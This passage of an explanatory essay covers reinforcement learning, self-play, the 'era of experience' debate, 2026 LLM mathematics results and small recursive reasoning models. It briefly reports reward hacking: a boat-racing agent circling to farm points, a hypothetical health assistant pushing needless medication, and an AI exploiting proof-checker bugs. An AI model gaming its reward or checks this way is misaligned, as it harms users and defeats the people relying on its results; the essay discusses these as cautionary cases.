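An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The reward is a number that the environment returns after each action, such as 1 for the move that wins a game and 0 for every other move. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. A discount of 0.9 shrinks a reward by a tenth for every step of delay, so a point that arrives ten steps later counts for about 0.35.

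An agent needs values because rewards often come late. A game of Go can last 200 moves, and the result alone doesn't show which of them were good. A method called temporal difference learning gives the agent something to learn from at every move, by shifting the value of each situation towards the value of the one that follows:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the present situation, s′ is the next one, r is the reward, γ is the discount and α is the step size, which sets how much the agent corrects at once. Suppose the agent values its position at 0.5, makes a move, receives no reward and reaches a position that it values at 0.8. With a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1:

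1. Seen from one step earlier, the new position is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.
2. The old estimate of 0.5 was therefore 0.22 too low.
3. The agent corrects a tenth of the error, so the value becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.522.

If this keeps happening, the value climbs towards 0.72. Many agents also use the error to adjust the policy. The move turned out better than expected, so the agent becomes more likely to choose it again. Over many games, the effect of a win spreads back from the last move to the earlier ones that led to it.

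### How self-play passed human play

DeepMind first trained the original AlphaGo's policy network to imitate strong human players, using about 30 million positions from their games, until it could predict their moves 57% of the time. AlphaGo then improved by playing against versions of itself before beating Lee Sedol 4–1.

AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, started with the rules and no human games. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. It learns in four steps:

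1. The network looks at the board and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. Suppose it gives three possible moves 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
2. A search explores 800 continuations and spends more of them on moves that keep turning out well. Suppose 160 begin with the first move, 600 with the second and 40 with the third.
3. The program picks its move at random in proportion to those counts, so it will probably play the second.
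4. When the game ends, training shifts the network's probabilities towards the search's shares of 0.2, 0.75 and 0.05, and shifts its estimate towards the actual result.

Leaving out a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, the loss for each position is

L = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

where z is the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's estimate of it, πₐ is the search's share for move a, and pₐ is the network's probability for that move. The search looks further ahead than the network can on its own, so the network always has a slightly stronger player to copy. A better network then makes the next search stronger.

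After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games for comparison. That network predicted human experts' moves better, but the self-taught one was beating it within a day.

Go also suits this method unusually well because a computer can simulate the game exactly, every finished game has a clear winner, and playing another game takes very little computation.

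### The argument for an era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that when AI research turned to LLMs, it gave up a valuable ability of earlier agents to discover their own knowledge. The game-playing agents of the 2010s, for example, found strategies in chess and Go that human players later adopted. But those agents never progressed from closed problems with exact rewards to the open problems of ordinary life. Training on human text avoided that difficulty because the text contains examples of almost every task. In their view, however, it also limits AI to what people already know.

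Silver and Sutton give several reasons for that ceiling. The best human data is running out, and it cannot contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered. Human ratings also limit what an agent can learn. If an expert judges a cake recipe only by reading it, the agent can never learn that a strange-looking recipe tastes good, but it can if people eat the cake and report what they think. Silver and Sutton call a reward based on eating the cake "grounded" because it measures the consequences of an action instead of somebody's opinion in advance.

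"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, proposes agents that would learn over months or years instead of treating each conversation as new. They would act through software, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as by chatting. Their rewards would come from measurements such as exam results or the strength of a new material. They could also reason in ways that don't resemble human thought.

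AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, is a strong example of learning from experience, although it started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated another 100 million through reinforcement learning, trying steps that a proof checker accepted or rejected. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

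A personal essay, *Experience Is More Than Reward*, objects that an agent can go beyond human knowledge without going beyond language. A fixed collection of old text gives an agent something to imitate, but a conversation or an error message can also give it new information. The objection is fair, and Silver and Sutton partly allow for it by counting human reports as grounded rewards. The important distinction is whether a model learns from the results of its own actions, which it can do through language.

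### Sutton's OaK architecture

Sutton has also proposed a design for such an agent, called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". Sutton argued in earlier lecture slides that AI researchers have moved reluctantly towards experience over seven decades, first giving programs experience, then defining goals, the current state and finally knowledge in terms of it. On this view, knowing something means being able to predict experience. An OaK agent would build up such predictions by itself.

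An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk to the door". OaK would create new ones in a repeating cycle. Take a kitchen robot:

1. It forms a feature, a signal that seems useful to track, such as whether the water is boiling.
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true.
3. It learns an option that achieves this, by filling the kettle and switching it on.
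4. It learns a model of the option that predicts where the robot will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way.
5. It plans with that model, treating "boil water" as a single step.

Planning in large steps greatly reduces the number of sequences an agent has to consider. With four possible actions at each of 20 moments, there are about a trillion sequences. If the agent instead chooses among four options that each last five moments, there are only 256. In OaK, every part keeps learning, and each weight has its own learning rate, which the agent adjusts from experience.

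Sutton presented OaK as a vision in 2025, and it still requires solutions to open problems. Neural networks that train continually tend to lose old skills or the ability to learn new ones. Nobody has a dependable method for inventing good features either, such as the robot's idea of boiling, and the rest of the cycle can't work without them.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, takes the argument further than the essay does. According to Fortune (2026), it was formed in November 2025, two months before Silver became a director. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin say the company aims to build a "superlearner" that would discover everything from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience. They summarise the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." The agent would learn from the consequences of its actions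 in a simulated world designed to teach it. Huang and Lin work at Sequoia, an investor in the company, and their post describes its ambitions.

Ineffable Intelligence is assembling people and computing power for a very large experiment. In June 2026 it chose Google Cloud to supply its infrastructure, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September it gave six new recruits the title of cofounder (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Three of them, Wojciech Czarnecki, Junhyuk Oh and Chris Apps, had worked with Silver on an agent that reached grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II.

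That StarCraft agent began by imitating humans, as did AlphaGo and AlphaProof. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are the main precedents for learning without human examples, but their designers gave them the complete rules of a game. Ineffable must instead build a world rich enough to make language, science or engineering worth discovering, and find rewards that lead an agent to discover them.

### Learning rules that a machine found

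Researchers designed the value update above by hand, deciding that the agent should predict future reward and writing the formula for correcting the prediction. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind let a computer make most of these choices.

The system trains many agents at once in different games. Each agent outputs a policy, a conventional estimate of value, and lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. A separate meta-network takes in a sequence of the agent's outputs and rewards and produces targets for all the outputs. The agent then adjusts its own network towards those targets, so the meta-network acts as the learning rule. To train the meta-network, the system calculates which small changes to its weights would have led the agents to earn more reward after learning, and makes those changes.

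The team discovered one rule on 57 Atari games. It beat every published hand-designed method on that benchmark, with a typical score almost 14 times the human reference score. It also outperformed them on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used in its discovery. A rule discovered on a wider set of 103 environments transferred better still. Some of the unlabelled numbers predicted important events, such as a large reward, which suggests that the system had found useful things to predict besides value.

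This is good evidence that machines can improve how an agent learns from reward, and it fits Sutton's "bitter lesson". But all the environments had a score. The discovered rule doesn't help choose a reward for tasks that have no score, such as running a school, and agents still need enormous numbers of attempts to learn.

### Where learning from reward breaks down

An agent that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from. If a lock opens only after ten correct moves in a row, with four choices each time, an agent that presses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, and all its failures look equally bad. DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent had this problem with Montezuma's Revenge and scored zero, because the player must cross a room full of hazards to fetch a key before earning any points.

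Human data makes this problem far smaller. Suppose a model has been trained on enough text about locks to give the correct move a probability of 0.8 each time. It then opens the lock on about 11% of attempts, which gives reinforcement learning plenty of successes to learn from. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that human data reduced the need for exploration. An agent that starts from nothing, as Ineffable intends, lacks this help.

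One alternative is to reward curiosity by giving the agent a bonus for reaching situations it predicts badly, which leads it to explore unfamiliar places. But when researchers put a television showing random images in a maze, such agents stopped exploring and watched it, because they could never learn to predict the images.

Large amounts of trial and error also require a simulator. OpenAI's agents for the video game Dota 2 played about 45,000 years of the game in ten months by running many copies at once. A robot arm, a hospital or a classroom runs only in real time. OpenAI tried to get around this by training a robot hand on simulated Rubik's cubes, varying the friction, size and lighting so that the real world would look like one more variation. The real hand completed only about 20% of the hardest scrambles. An agent can practise inside a learned world model instead, as Dreamer 4 does,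 if the model is accurate enough.

In science, delay can be a more serious problem than cost. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug still needs trials that cannot happen overnight. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, and the same method would be useless if each result took a year to arrive.

Rewards also fail when they measure something slightly different from what people want. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players. A health assistant rewarded for users' low resting heart rates could similarly earn a high reward by recommending medication to people who don't need it.

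Silver and Sutton suggest correcting rewards during learning. A neural network would combine measurements such as sleep and heart rate into a reward, and that combination would gradually change in response to the user's satisfaction. *Experience Is More Than Reward* argues that they never explain how this would work. The proposal would let people correct a bad reward, but only if they noticed the problem, and an agent could learn to raise measured satisfaction in unwelcome ways.

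Mathematics avoids most of these difficulties because a computer can check the correctness of proofs written in languages such as Lean. But Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that past bugs in Lean allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that an AI with enough motivation could exploit such flaws. Independent checkers are therefore valuable, and mathematicians have several.

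### What language models discovered in 2026

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Most experts believed that a carefully spaced grid was close to the best arrangement. In May 2026, OpenAI announced an infinite family of arrangements that does better, by a margin that grows as a power of the number of points. The company says a new general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics found them. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* identifies the model as an LLM.

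In October, OpenAI's AI refuted an even more widely used assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a proof checked in Lean. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every setting of n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis held that every method must still take exponential time in the worst case. Many other results in computer science depended on it. Anthropic published its own refutation, in which an internal Claude model, also an LLM, had found the central algorithm with no human input.

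These two results are especially strong evidence that an LLM can do more than repeat its sources. Silver and Sutton warn that an agent without grounding in real-world data becomes an "echo chamber" of human knowledge. But the papers available for training mostly treated the grid as nearly optimal and the Exponential Time Hypothesis as true, so a model that only repeated them would have reached the same conclusions.

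On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large release of results from an internal frontier model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 problems in the release, roughly 9% of the 4,000 or so that OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements, which a search through cases cannot do. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens.

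One result in the release was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate answers to many optimisation problems are hard to compute. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found the paper horribly written, but said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the codes that specialists had been using. Her description suggests that a model whose training began with human writing can produce a new idea.

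### How much the mathematician contributed

The Riemann hypothesis describes how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered a partial result in October that human experts had already worked through. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof made with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the proof's 17 million lines of code, and several independent checkers had accepted it.

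Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done this alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length a statement by Alpöge that supports much of this claim. Alpöge decided to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to the right counterpart of that setting. Claude then supplied dozens of surprising steps. In one, it set the length of a chain of transformations to the square root of the length of the sum under study, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

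The Riemann proof is therefore stronger evidence of what a mathematician can do with an LLM than of what an LLM can do alone. The October results are better evidence of what an LLM can do alone. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises Quanta's account that most of them came from a single prompt. More results followed on 23 November, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the two proofs give different lower bounds on the size of the calculation, though both exceed any polynomial.

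In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede reject the word "proof" for such work because they think a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so few people will gain insight from it soon. Their definition reasonably describes what mathematicians value, but it doesn't support the claim that LLMs cannot find anything new. A 3-SAT algorithm can be faster than earlier ones even if no one understands it, and researchers posted simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result within days.

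### Are these models learners from experience?

Silver and Sutton argue in their essay that imitation "in isolation" is unlikely to produce superhuman ability across many important subjects, a more careful claim than the slogan that LLMs cannot discover anything. They also name DeepSeek's use of reinforcement learning as an early sign of the new era. The Decoder likewise links the same family of methods to AlphaGo and to reasoning models. By these standards, the LLMs of 2026 have moved part of the way toward learning from experience.

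| What Silver and Sutton ask for | LLMs in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Learning over one long stream of experience | Mostly no; the weights normally stay fixed between releases |
| Acting in an environment | Yes with code, websites and proof checkers; very little in the physical world |
| Rewards based on consequences | In part; training combines checkable answers with human preferences |
| Reasoning free of human habits | Mostly no; models write out their steps in ordinary language |

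Their definition of reinforcement learning also includes adapting without changing the weights. In this sense, an LLM agent that tries a proof, reads the checker's error message and tries again is learning from experience, although it may not retain what it learned after the session ends.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish enough about their training to show how much of the success came from reinforcement learning rather than from more text or larger models. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of its results. But the most dramatic advances came in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked, which is consistent with a large role for reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to generalise to "anything you can definitely test".

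The results of 2026 therefore fit the essay's emphasis on experience, but they are much harder to reconcile with abandoning human data. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio found that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. An agent without pretraining would have to invent that body of work before it could use it, and a proof checker would not steer it toward that work, because the checker accepts any valid proof, whether the theorem is trivial or deep. AlphaGo Zero never had to choose which questions were worth pursuing, because Go has a single fixed goal.

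Ineffable could still be right that human habits hold a learner back in the long run, as imitation did in Go. But since 2025, it has had to compete with LLMs that have both learned from years of human mathematics and practiced extensively on problems with checkable answers.

### Einstein's leap and the 1911 test

Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, makes a narrower argument in *LLMs Can't Jump* (2026). It starts from a 1952 letter in which Albert Einstein described how theories arise. A scientist has experiences, leaps from them to basic principles, deduces consequences from those principles and compares the consequences with further experience. Logic covers the deduction, but no logical path leads from the experiences to the principles.

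Zahavy accepts that LLMs are good at finding patterns in data and increasingly good at deduction, but argues that they lack the ability to make leaps to new ideas. Einstein made such a leap at the start of his work on general relativity, when he realized that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight. Zahavy connects such thoughts to physical experience and proposes that AI will need world models that let it imagine and vary physical situations.

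Mathematics offers only partial evidence against this. The new code in the Unique Games proof was an invention, but it helped address a question that people had already stated precisely, within rules they had already accepted, whereas Einstein changed the principles themselves. But anyone can describe the falling person in a sentence, and LLMs have read many such descriptions, so it isn't obvious that the leap requires a body or a simulator. Some confident claims about what LLMs will never do have also proved wrong in the past year.

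Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that could help settle whether a system trained on human knowledge can go beyond it. The system would be trained only on what people knew in 1911, then tested on whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The clues were available by 1911, including a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit and Einstein's own early papers on gravity. Silver and Sutton similarly suggest that an agent trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago might have explained physical problems in terms of Newton's mechanics, and that only contact with the real world advances science.

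The 1911 cutoff has to be enforced strictly, because a single later textbook in the training data could reveal the answer. The surviving text from before 1911 is also a small fraction of the 20 trillion tokens used to train a model like Nemotron 3 Ultra, so a failure might only reflect too little training data rather than a lack of creativity. A success would make Zahavy's claim very difficult to defend.

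## Small models that reason by repeated refinement, and models that keep learning

Leading LLMs train on trillions of tokens of text. Several groups have tried to get reasoning from far less data by having a very small network revise its answer many times before giving it. Others want models whose weights keep changing after release. Enthusiasts often treat the two approaches as one movement because both try to learn more from each example than an LLM does.

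### A draft and many revisions

Suppose a cell in a Sudoku could hold a 4 or a 7. A program that fills in the grid from left to right has to choose, and a wrong 4 can spoil every cell that depends on it. A refining network drafts all 81 cells at once, and on a later pass it can change the 4 to a 7 because the column already contains a 4. Reasoning LLMs can also revise by writing out their attempts in words, but a refining network revises inside its latent representations, so nobody can read the steps.

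Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, described a network of this kind with 27 million weights. Most of the team works at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a fast module and a slow one, an idea taken from brain regions that work at different speeds:

1. The network turns the puzzle into lists of numbers.
2. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's current state.
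3. The slow module takes in the result and updates its own state once.
4. The two modules repeat steps 2 and 3, and the network turns the slow module's state into a draft answer.
5. The network starts again from where it stopped, for up to 16 rounds. A learned score can end the process early.

Each module has only four layers, but repeating them gives the network an effective depth of 384 layers. Training compares the draft with the correct answer after every round, so the network learns to improve whatever draft it has.

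Wang and colleagues tested HRM on three kinds of puzzle. A good solving program makes an average of 22 wrong guesses per puzzle in Sudoku-Extreme. Maze-Hard requires finding the shortest route through a 30-by-30 maze. The third test is François Chollet's ARC-AGI. In each task, the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be "mirror the picture and turn red squares blue". The first version dates from 2019, and ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, combines several rules in one task.

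HRM had no pretraining and about 1,000 examples for each kind of puzzle. Swapping all the 3s and 8s in a Sudoku gives another valid Sudoku, and such changes turn 1,000 puzzles into about a million training samples, according to *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026). Trained from 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, the model solved 55%. The nearly perfect Sudoku results described in the HRM paper's summary came from an experiment with 3.8 million different training puzzles.

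### One network with two layers

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified the design. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one network with two layers, and the usual version has 7 million weights. It keeps track of the question x, the current answer y and a working state z:

z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

Here f is the network. It can do both jobs because only the first update includes the question. The model runs this pair of updates three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. One round has the depth of 42 layers.

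HRM saved memory by tracing errors back through only the last update of each module. A theorem justifies this shortcut if the loop has settled into a stable state, but Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that HRM stopped after a handful of updates, well before it settled. Tracing errors through the whole sequence of updates raised TRM's Sudoku score from 56.5% to 87.4%. Most attempts to make the model bigger reduced its accuracy. Using four layers instead of two cut the score to 79.5%, probably because the larger network memorised the few training puzzles.

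| Model | Weights | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, single pass | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5 to 19 million | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0% | 0% | 15.8% | 1.3% |

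TRM also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.0% and 4.9% on the two ARC-AGI versions. Grok 4 scored higher than TRM, with 66.7% and 16.0%. Training the Sudoku model took less than 36 hours on a single GPU. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI contests, gave TRM its top paper award for 2025.

### What produced HRM's score

HRM's results spread quickly on social media, where people mostly credited its brain-like design. For *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, the ARC Prize foundation tested the model on tasks that it keeps off the internet. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-1 score was lower than on the public tasks, but much too high for a model that had only memorised them. The foundation's team then changed one part of the system at a time.

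| Change | Result on ARC-AGI-1's public tasks |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Allow two rounds of refinement in place of one | 13 points higher |
| Allow eight rounds in place of one | Score doubles |
| Train only on the tasks used for evaluation | 31%, down from 41% |
| Make 30 variants of each task, not 1,000 | Within 4% of the best score |

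The outer loop of draft and revision therefore helped far more than the hierarchy, which had little effect. The loop mattered mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but allowed only one on the test still beat a model trained with one round by more than 15 points.

The fourth row of the table has the widest consequences. When HRM answers a task, it receives only the new grid and an identification number, not the task's example pairs, so it must learn during training which rule belongs to that number. Training on the evaluation tasks' examples was allowed because the test answers stayed hidden, but HRM can't attempt a new puzzle until someone has trained it on that puzzle's examples. ARC Prize concludes that training stores a small program for each task in the weights.

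In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde matched TRM's score with a small, ordinary transformer trained from scratch on the puzzles' examples in an hour and a half. ARC-AGI scores are therefore poor evidence that recursion is the better method, though it may still be better for Sudoku and mazes, where the single-pass transformer solved nothing.

### Attractor models

If a loop eventually settles, a computer can look for the end point directly. Take the rule "halve the number and add 3". Repeating it from 0 gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, approaching 6. Solving y = y/2 + 3 gives 6 at once. The number 6 is called a fixed point of the rule. It is also an attractor, because the sequence approaches it from any starting number.

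In *Solve the Loop* (May 2026), Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad built networks called attractor models on this principle. One part of the model produces an initial answer, and a second part supplies the rule for refining it. A solver then searches for the answer that the rule would leave unchanged. The model stops when another pass would change almost nothing, so hard cases can get more passes. Training needs no more memory for a long loop than for a short one.

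An attractor model with 27 million weights, trained on about 1,000 examples, solved 91.4% of Sudoku-Extreme and 93.1% of Maze-Hard. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad compare its Sudoku score with the 74.7% scored by the version of TRM that uses attention. It beats TRM's best version on Sudoku by 4 points, with over five times as many weights. At 7 million weights, the attractor model did worse than TRM on both tests. Its advantage is that it improved with size, while TRM fell to 0% on both tests when they enlarged it to 27 million weights. The LLMs in their comparison, which date from 2025, all scored 0%.

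They also trained attractor models on ordinary text, an experiment not included in the original HRM or TRM paper. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 12 is equivalent to choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

| Measure | Attractor, 770 million weights | Transformer, 770 million | Transformer, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text | 12.09 | 13.08 | 11.95 |
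| Perplexity on Lambada, a separate text test | 15.21 | 22.37 | 17.26 |
| Core, a set of language tasks | 26.8 | 22.4 | 25.5 |
| Extended version of Core | 15.4 | 14.2 | 15.9 |

The attractor model beats a transformer of its own size on all four rows, and beats the larger transformer, which was trained on twice as much text, on two of them. That is a good result, but commercial LLMs are hundreds of times larger, and many promising designs have lost their lead when scaled up.

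When Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad switched off the solver in the trained language models and used the first proposal, quality barely changed, because the proposing part had learned to start close to the final answer. ARC Prize found something similar in HRM. In both cases, refinement may be more useful for training a network than for reasoning about a new problem.

### From puzzles to everything else

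A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* compared a Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) trained only on ARC-AGI to an AlphaZero trained only on Go. The two networks are similar in size, with perhaps 23 million weights for AlphaZero. Nobody took AlphaZero's skill at Go as evidence that it could use language.

Researchers train a separate refining model for each family of puzzles. The TRM version that does best on Sudoku gets every maze wrong because it replaces attention with fixed connections between positions, which work on a grid of 81 cells but fail on one of 900. Training also relies on each puzzle having an exact answer to compare against. A request to plan a conference has no such answer, and several plans may be good, but TRM always gives the same single output for a given input. Some of the successors listed in *Simpler Tiny Recursive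 Models* (2026) can generate varied answers, but none can store much knowledge. A model with 27 million weights takes up about as much space as a few dozen photographs, which leaves little room for the facts that ordinary questions depend on.

LLMs have overtaken the small models on the puzzles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open LLM with 176 billion weights, about 25,000 times as many as TRM. The system scored 87.22 on the contest's public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, running on four modest GPUs without internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry on the private tasks, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

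ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static grids with small games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the two leading LLMs of the time scored 0.43% and 0.18%. By late October, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, according to its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the model scored 99.9% in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's own interface. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% in a similarly adapted set-up.

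The small models are still remarkably efficient, and they are a much better choice than an LLM for solving one kind of puzzle millions of times. But HRM became famous for the argument that LLMs cannot solve such puzzles, and that argument held up for little more than a year.

### Energy-based models

HRM and TRM learn to improve a draft answer, whereas an energy-based model learns to give any complete answer a number, called its energy. The energy is low when the parts of the answer fit together and fit the question. To answer a question, the program searches for the answer with the lowest energy.

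Suppose the task is to find two numbers that add up to 10 and differ by 4. A suitable energy is

E(x, y) = (x + y − 10)² + (x − y − 4)²

which is zero only when both conditions hold. The program starts with a guess and repeatedly moves both numbers in the direction that lowers the energy fastest:

| Step | x | y | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
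| 3 | 6.75 | 3.25 | 0.25 |

The search converges on 7 and 3 by changing both numbers together, without fixing one before trying the other. V-JEPA 2 plans robot movements in a similar way, scoring whole candidate actions by how close they would bring the robot to its goal.

In this example a person wrote the energy function. For most tasks a network has to learn it, by lowering the energy of correct answers and raising that of wrong ones. If training only lowered the energy of correct answers, the network could give every answer zero energy, which is the same failure as a collapsed JEPA. Search can also fail, because many problems have wrong answers with lower energy than all their neighbours. For example, a school timetable might have a single clash that every possible swap makes worse, and a program that only accepts changes that lower the energy will stop there.

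Radical Ventures names Logical Intelligence and Flapping Airplanes among the start-ups that follow this approach. According to Radical, they argue that generating text one token at a time is structurally unsuited to problems that need a verifiably correct answer. An energy-based model would judge whole solutions and could use one objective for perception, planning and reasoning.

The argument about verification has become harder to defend. In 2026 LLMs produced proofs of famous conjectures, one token at a time, and the proof checker Lean confirmed them. A learned energy function offers no such guarantee, since a low score means only that the network rates the answer highly, and the network can be wrong. The approach looks more promising for problems such as timetables, chip layouts or delivery routes, where hundreds of conditions interact and a half-finished answer is hard to judge. Even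 there it has to compete with conventional optimisation software, and with LLMs that can write and run it.

### Searching for programs

Chollet has long preferred program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that explains the examples. For the ARC-AGI task above, the program would be "mirror, then recolour red as blue". Such a program gives the right result on grids of any size, and a person can read it. A network like HRM instead goes straight from the input to the output, leaving its rule implicit in the weights. ARC Prize expects this approach to generalise badly.

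Program search is difficult because there are so many possible programs. With 50 basic operations, there are about 6 million programs of four steps and 39 trillion of eight. If a neural network could narrow the choice to five likely operations at each step, only about 390,000 eight-step programs would remain. In early 2025 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded a company, Ndea, to combine deep learning and program search in this way. Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at Ndea, led the analysis of HRM. The prediction about generalisation is therefore also the premise of his employer's research, though this doesn't make the measurements less reliable, and the code is public.

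In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how far search can go without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, looks for the rules that compress a task's examples most. It solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public tasks, more than TRM, at a cost of $0.000035 per task. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, so the two methods solve partly different sets of puzzles.

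The most successful program synthesis on ARC-AGI now uses LLMs. Frieder's agents write programs that transform the grids, run the programs, and revise them when the output is wrong. Pretraining on code makes an LLM good at choosing which program to try next, which is the guidance that program search lacked. Chollet's emphasis on explicit programs has held up well, but these results give less support to the idea that program synthesis has to replace LLMs.

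### Why networks forget

Every system described so far stops learning when its developers stop training it. Continual learning would remove that limit, but a network that learns something new tends to lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A model with two weights can show how learning a new task makes a model fail at an old one. Suppose the model does task A correctly whenever its weights add up to 4, and training has left them at 2 and 2. Task B requires the first weight to be 3. Training on B alone raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 2, so the sum is now 5 and the model fails at A. Weights of 3 and 1 would have solved both tasks, but nothing in the training on B lowered the second weight.

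Each of an LLM's billions of weights contributes to many abilities, so training on new material can damage earlier skills. Developers avoid this by training on all the material in random order. An assistant that learns on the job can't do that, because it may see a week of tax returns and then a week of contracts. It can keep rehearsing old examples alongside new ones, but this takes more computation as the examples accumulate. It can also protect the weights that matter most for earlier skills, but this leaves less and less freedom to learn new ones.

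In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) report that attempts to add continual learning to LLMs have degraded the original training. They contrast this with the human brain, which consolidates new memories during sleep with little damage to older ones. Living things also learn at many speeds, from seconds to years, while an LLM has only slow pretraining and fast inference.

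### Learning during the test

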